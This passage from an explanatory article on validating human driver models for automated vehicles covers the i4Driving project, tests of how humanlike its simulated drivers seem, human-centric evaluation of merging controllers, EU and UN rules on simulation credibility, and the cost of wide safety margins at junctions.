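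The other three authors work at TU Delft, the paper went through peer review, and the team has released the code and simulation data, so other researchers can change the planning capacity or the collision penalty and see how the results change. Waymo is also working with regulators and with SAE, an engineering standards organization, to agree on how to use such models. The conflict of interest remains, but outsiders can use the code and data to look for settings that favor the company.

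The license allows research, teaching and published benchmarking, but not commercial use, so a rival manufacturer can't simply adopt ReD to test its own vehicles. The code also lacks the information an outsider would need to check a claim about a particular collision. For Santa Monica, that would include the paths of the car and the child, the moment she became visible, and the speed Waymo assumed a careful person would have been driving.

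## What should designers ask of a model before relying on it?

Most tests of driver models examine one property at a time, such as path error, response time or behavior in a single kind of emergency. Before using a model, a designer has to combine such results and find out what is missing for the intended use. A European project, i4Driving, tried to work out how to do this for simulated drivers.

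### A library of simulated drivers

The European Union funded i4Driving from October 2022 to March 2026 to develop a set of human driver models against which assessors could compare automated vehicles in simulation. *A model library of driving behaviours*, an article in the EU's research database CORDIS, predicted that the models could serve as this baseline as soon as the project ended.

The project's driver model grew out of an older motorway model whose simulated cars follow, change lanes and never crash. *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (Tang, Zillmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driver that now speeds up or moves over when somebody follows too closely, and perceives distances and speeds with some error. Each task, such as watching the car ahead or looking for a gap, takes up mental capacity. When the tasks together demand more than the driver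 has, perception becomes slower and less accurate. Overload can then lead to danger without an engineer scripting it.

i4Driving also developed a method for judging how far to believe a simulation. CCAM Partnership's *i4Driving*, a page from the European body that coordinates research on automated mobility, separates uncertainty about a model's inputs, its parameters and its structure, meaning the choice of equations. The researchers run a simulation many times with different plausible values, then use global sensitivity analysis to find which uncertain quantities matter most. A standard measure for a quantity X and a result Y is

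S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

which is the share of the variation in Y that would disappear, on average, if X were known exactly.

In the left-turn example, the evidence accumulation model with constant drift gives the waiting driver a 36% chance of turning. If the vehicle is actually 64 m away instead of 60 m (an input error), the chance rises to 41%. If the critical gap is one second shorter (a parameter error), it rises to 56%. A regression fitted to the same drivers (a different model structure) gives 19%. Better knowledge of drivers would therefore improve this prediction more than better sensors would.

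According to *i4Driving project*, the CCAM Partnership's summary of the final results, the models can react to one another in simulation and support benchmarks based on a whole population of drivers. An assessor could simulate the same cut-in with a thousand different drivers and require the automated vehicle to do better than the median driver, or than nearly all of them. The project also made its software, data and test scenarios public. But the summary doesn't include a figure for how closely the simulated drivers' crashes match real ones, and an assessor would need one before using those drivers as a baseline.

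### Do the simulated drivers seem human?

Tang and colleagues tested whether people find the i4Driving model realistic. Thirty people drove in a simulator alongside a pink car, which either the model or a hidden human driver controlled from a second simulator. The researchers told participants that computers controlled every pink car. Each person met both kinds of driver in three motorway situations:

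- The pink car merged from an on-ramp just ahead of the participant.
- The participant followed the pink car as it caught up with a slow truck.
- The two cars had to swap lanes before the motorway split.

Participants repeated each situation three times, described aloud what the pink car was doing, and then rated it from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the model as less realistic and less predictable than the human in all three situations. It also seemed less safe to them in the merge and the lane swap. Tang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The researchers counted a realism rating of 5 or more as a guess that the driver was human and 3 or less as a guess that it was the model, and left out ratings of 4. By that measure, participants were right in 105 of 156 drives, or 67%.

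That is well above the 50% expected from guessing. The published table seems to have its labels swapped, since it lists 108 drives by the human when only 90 took place. If the labels are switched back, participants found the model realistic in 40 of 77 drives and the human in 68 of 79, so the model passed as human about half the time but was clearly less convincing than a person.

The participants' spoken comments are more useful to an engineer than their ratings. When participants sped up to block the merging car, it sometimes drove along the shoulder or disappeared at the end of the ramp, and 15 of the 30 remarked on this. The model looks for a gap by following a car in the next lane and ignores the cars behind, and it has no rule for a failed merge. Sixteen participants complained that the simulated car cut them off sharply in the lane swap. Eight noticed that it ignored their turn signal,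 which the simulator never sent to the model.

The experiment itself caused some of the complaints. The researchers made the car enter the ramp unusually fast so that the two cars would meet, and a data delay made it drift off-center. They also used only the settings for an average driver, so the study didn't test the variety of drivers the project set out to represent. Seeming human is also a limited test, because people can judge whether a car merges oddly but not whether its rate of dangerous mistakes is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

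### Putting people in front of the controller

Interaction-aware controllers need a test in the other direction, of how people fare when the software drives. Developers mostly test these controllers against recorded cars or simple driver models. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, propose measuring four things with human participants:

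- *Effect*: whether people feel safe and comfortable.
- *Perception*: whether people can tell what the vehicle intends and find its behavior appropriate.
- *Effort*: how much attention and work the encounter takes.
- *Ability*: whether the vehicle completes its maneuver without a collision, and how closely it moves like a human-driven car.

The researchers tried this on a well-known controller in a merging task. Twenty people, in pairs, wore virtual-reality headsets and each drove 40 trials, half against each other and half against the controller. The researchers told them that they were always driving against each other.

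The controller did about as well as a person by the usual measures, but the study was too small to show that it is as safe. It collided in 11 of 400 trials, compared with 3 of 400 trials between people. Scarì and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, but if the trials were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 6% of the time.

The other measures showed clearer differences. People spent significantly longer looking at the vehicle when the controller drove it, and they felt safe less often at the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colors drove differently, though nobody had told them that color marked the controller. Several called the controller's cars unpredictable or aggressive. In response, five people sped up or overtook, while seven became more cautious. A driver model based on one typical reaction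 would have been wrong about many of them.

Longer looks may not mean more mental work, since an odd color can also attract attention. The participants were mostly students and researchers at one university, the simulator had no mirrors, and the researchers had to retune the controller for it. The results are therefore weak evidence about other controllers, but they show that a controller can complete its merges while making them harder for the people around it.

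### What the rules require of simulation

A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence for approval has to show that the simulation is credible. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The version in force is dated March 24, 2026. Its third annex covers reporting after the vehicle enters service and the credibility of the *virtual toolchain*, the set of programs that simulates the vehicle and its surroundings.

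The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made the latest changes, adding rules for automated valet parking but leaving the part on simulation unchanged. Manufacturers can now seek approval for unlimited numbers of valet parking systems, while other driverless vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two texts on automated driving. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals, and a parallel global technical regulation is for countries with other systems, such as the United States. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on July 30, and it takes effect six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object.

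UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. According to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by rFpro, a company that sells simulation software, the draft rules required manufacturers to document their toolchain's assumptions, limitations, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any mismatch between simulated and real tests. A late proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require them to document the scope of each toolchain.

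These are requirements to document and explain, and they leave much to judgment. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the UN working group told delegates that the rules rely more on safety management, monitoring and the safety case (the manufacturer's structured argument that the vehicle is safe) than on pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer therefore has to decide how realistic simulated drivers must be and defend that decision. It could validate its toolchain's braking distances to within a few centimeters and still simulate other drivers unrealistically, for example by having cars vanish at the end of a ramp.

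The rules will keep changing. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a second phase of work on credibility and testing, planned for 2026 to 2028. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### What to ask for each use

The table sets out what a designer should ask for, depending on what the model is for.

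| Ask for | Prediction on board | Interaction-aware planning | Simulated traffic | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Roads, speeds and inputs that software can check while driving | The same, plus the vehicle maneuvers that people have responded to | Encounters that simulated drivers can complete | Types of conflict, and how early the simulation starts |
| Unseen and critical tests | New cities, with dangerous scenes scored separately | Maneuvers left out of the fitting | Crash and near-crash rates in new places | Emergencies not used for tuning |
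| Behavior as well as error | Gaps accepted, false collisions | Who yields, and when | Range of drivers, including late and rude ones | Response times and escape maneuvers |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Predicted against observed frequencies, by situation | The same, for each action the vehicle might take | Frequency of each kind of behavior | Range of results as parameters vary |
| Closed-loop results with people | Supervised driving with the actual planner | People in a simulator, then on a test track | People driving among the simulated cars | People facing the same conflicts |
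| Fallback | Braking that doesn't depend on the prediction | A plan that is still safe if nobody yields | Physical tests of the decisive cases | A second model, and expert review |
| Monitoring | Surprises per 10,000 encounters | Changes in how people respond | Comparison with traffic the fleet records | Revision when new human data arrive |

Designers should first ask under what conditions the model is meant to work, because without stated conditions any failure can be dismissed as outside its intended use. "Urban driving" is too vague to check, but the vehicle's software can recognize "a stationary car waiting to turn left, with a time gap between 4.5 and 5.5 seconds", so the vehicle can become more cautious outside that range.

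Designers should choose the critical tests before tuning the model, and choose them by situation rather than by how drivers acted. They should also check how many tests a clean result is based on. If a model makes no serious mistakes in n independent tests, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is about 3% for 100 emergencies.

Behavior tests, such as Siebinga and colleagues' check of a maneuver and then its execution, find faults that don't show up in an average. A merging car that disappears adds little to a simulation's average error, but it invalidates any simulated test that includes it.

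A manufacturer that uses a reference driver should publish how much the result changes with the assumed response time. Waymo did not do this for Santa Monica.

Tests with people matter most for interaction-aware planning. A controller that relies on others giving way can succeed by alarming them, and that won't show up in its collision record.

A *fallback* should not share the model's mistakes, or it would fail in cases like the Zoox collision in Las Vegas. A separate check can compare each prediction with what happens next and brake when the two differ by more than a set amount. The size of that amount matters a lot. Suppose the vehicle predicts that the waiting driver will stay put, and she pulls out at 2 m/s². She has moved 0.25 m after half a second and 1 m after one second. At 50 km/h, the vehicle needs the distance it would cover in another 0.9 seconds to stop under full braking. A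 check that reacts at 0.25 m can therefore stop the vehicle in time if it is at least 1.4 seconds away when she starts moving, while one that reacts at 1 m needs 1.9 seconds.

Monitoring tests the claims made before release. If a model predicts a late pull-out in one of every 1,000 encounters, a fleet should record about 100 in 100,000 encounters, give or take 20. If it records 150, the model underestimates the risk. Crashes are too rare for this kind of check, so designers also need warning signs. The European Commission told the UN group in October 2026 that two simple measures, following distance and time to collision, separated crashes from normal driving well in the US SHRP2 recordings, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.83. But a short time to collision doesn't show whether the predictor, the planner or the other driver was at fault, so the vehicle should also log its predictions.

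### Two models at the left turn

A designer who needs an on-board predictor for the left-turn example could choose between Waymo's data-driven research model and the cognitive accumulation model that Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted in 2024.

| Requirement | Waymo's research model | Left-turn accumulation model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Partly: very varied training data, but no input for indicators or gaze | Yes, but narrow: a car first seen 80 m away, with a gap of 4.5 or 5.5 s |
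| Unseen and critical tests | Partly: large-scale tests on recordings, which contain very few crashes | Partly: predicted two new maneuvers well, but gives a 7% chance of a pull-out at 1.2 s |
| Behavior as well as error | Partly: failures in simulated driving, not gaps accepted | Yes: choices and response times |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Not for rare events: at most 1,024 sampled futures | No: 31% at 4.3 s, where a regression on the same people gives 19% |
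| Closed-loop results with people | No: replayed and simulated traffic | Partly: people reacted to the vehicle, but it didn't react to them |
| Fallback | Designer must add one | Designer must add one |
| Monitoring | Feasible with a large fleet | Feasible, and only seven numbers to refit |

The accumulation model's conditions are clear enough to show that the left-turn example falls outside them. The vehicle is 60 m and 4.3 seconds away, closer than in any trial of that experiment. Waymo's model has probably learned from many similar junctions, but it can't provide the small probabilities that the decision to slow down depends on.

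Neither model is ready to be the only basis for letting the vehicle hold its speed. A designer could use the network for the scene as a whole, correct its turning probabilities against recorded left turns at each time gap, and use the cognitive model to check how people respond when the vehicle slows. This approach would not handle pull-outs less than 1.2 seconds ahead, because neither model has reliable data on them and emergency braking comes too late. For those, the designer has to reduce the vehicle's speed.

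### Who checks, and what firms disclose

Under the EU and UN rules, the manufacturer writes the safety case, and an approval authority or its technical service assesses it. The assessor can run its own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these tests may be virtual, within the scope of the toolchain. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's toolchain, an unrealistic driver model would make the vehicle look safe in both sets of tests.

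An assessor needs driver models and scenarios that the manufacturer did not choose. i4Driving's public software and data could supply some, if someone corrects the faults Tang and colleagues found and maintains the models now that the funding has ended. An assessor could also keep a private set of recorded left turns and near-crashes and test every new version of a predictor on it. This would reveal an update that reduced average error but made left-turn probabilities worse.

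The UN talks have not settled how to regulate model updates. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles by auditing how companies manage data, testing and changes, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. Japan pointed out that the reasoning of end-to-end systems is hard to inspect or reproduce after a crash. Even if an audit shows that a company tested an update, the test results are still needed to judge whether the update is safe.

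Companies vary in what they disclose. Waymo released the code for ReD, but not the inputs for its Santa Monica comparison. Cruise and Zoox explained their wrong predictions in mandatory recall reports. In the United States, NHTSA has so far relied on voluntary guidance for automated driving. It is now revising that guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

Firms have a fair reason to protect their trained networks, which are expensive and could be copied by rivals. An assessor doesn't need the network itself, but does need the model's stated conditions, the number and type of critical tests, calibration figures for each situation, every failure, and the changes since the last version. Firms can disclose all of this without enabling a rival to rebuild the model.

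### Would a wide safety margin do instead?

An engineer might reply that most of this is unnecessary. If a vehicle drives slowly enough and keeps enough distance, it can stop in time no matter what other drivers do, so how well it predicts them hardly matters.

This is nearly true in a car park. A vehicle at 10 km/h stops within 1.3 m, assuming the reaction time and emergency braking from the left-turn example. The new EU rules for valet parking cap the speed at 30 km/h and require the system to avoid hitting anything that crosses or cuts into its path ahead. A crude predictor with a large margin may meet that standard.

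At the junction, the same approach quickly becomes expensive. To stop for a driver who pulls out T seconds ahead, the vehicle can go no faster than

v = 16 × (T − 0.3) meters per second

with the same reaction time and braking. For a warning of one second, that allows 40 km/h. For half a second, it allows 11.5 km/h, and covering the last 60 m takes 14 seconds longer than at 50 km/h. The vehicle would have to do this at every junction with a waiting car, while the traffic behind it braked too.

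The margin also changes what people do. When the vehicle is 60 m away and travelling at 11.5 km/h, it leaves a gap of almost 19 seconds, and nearly every waiting driver would turn. On a motorway, a long gap ahead of the vehicle lets others cut in, and the vehicle then has to drop back again.

Engineers also need driver models to test whether a margin is wide enough. The models must include bad driving, because almost any margin will pass in simulated traffic without it. A designer can compensate for a weak model with lower speeds and longer distances, but to set them, the designer needs to know how wrong the model can be.
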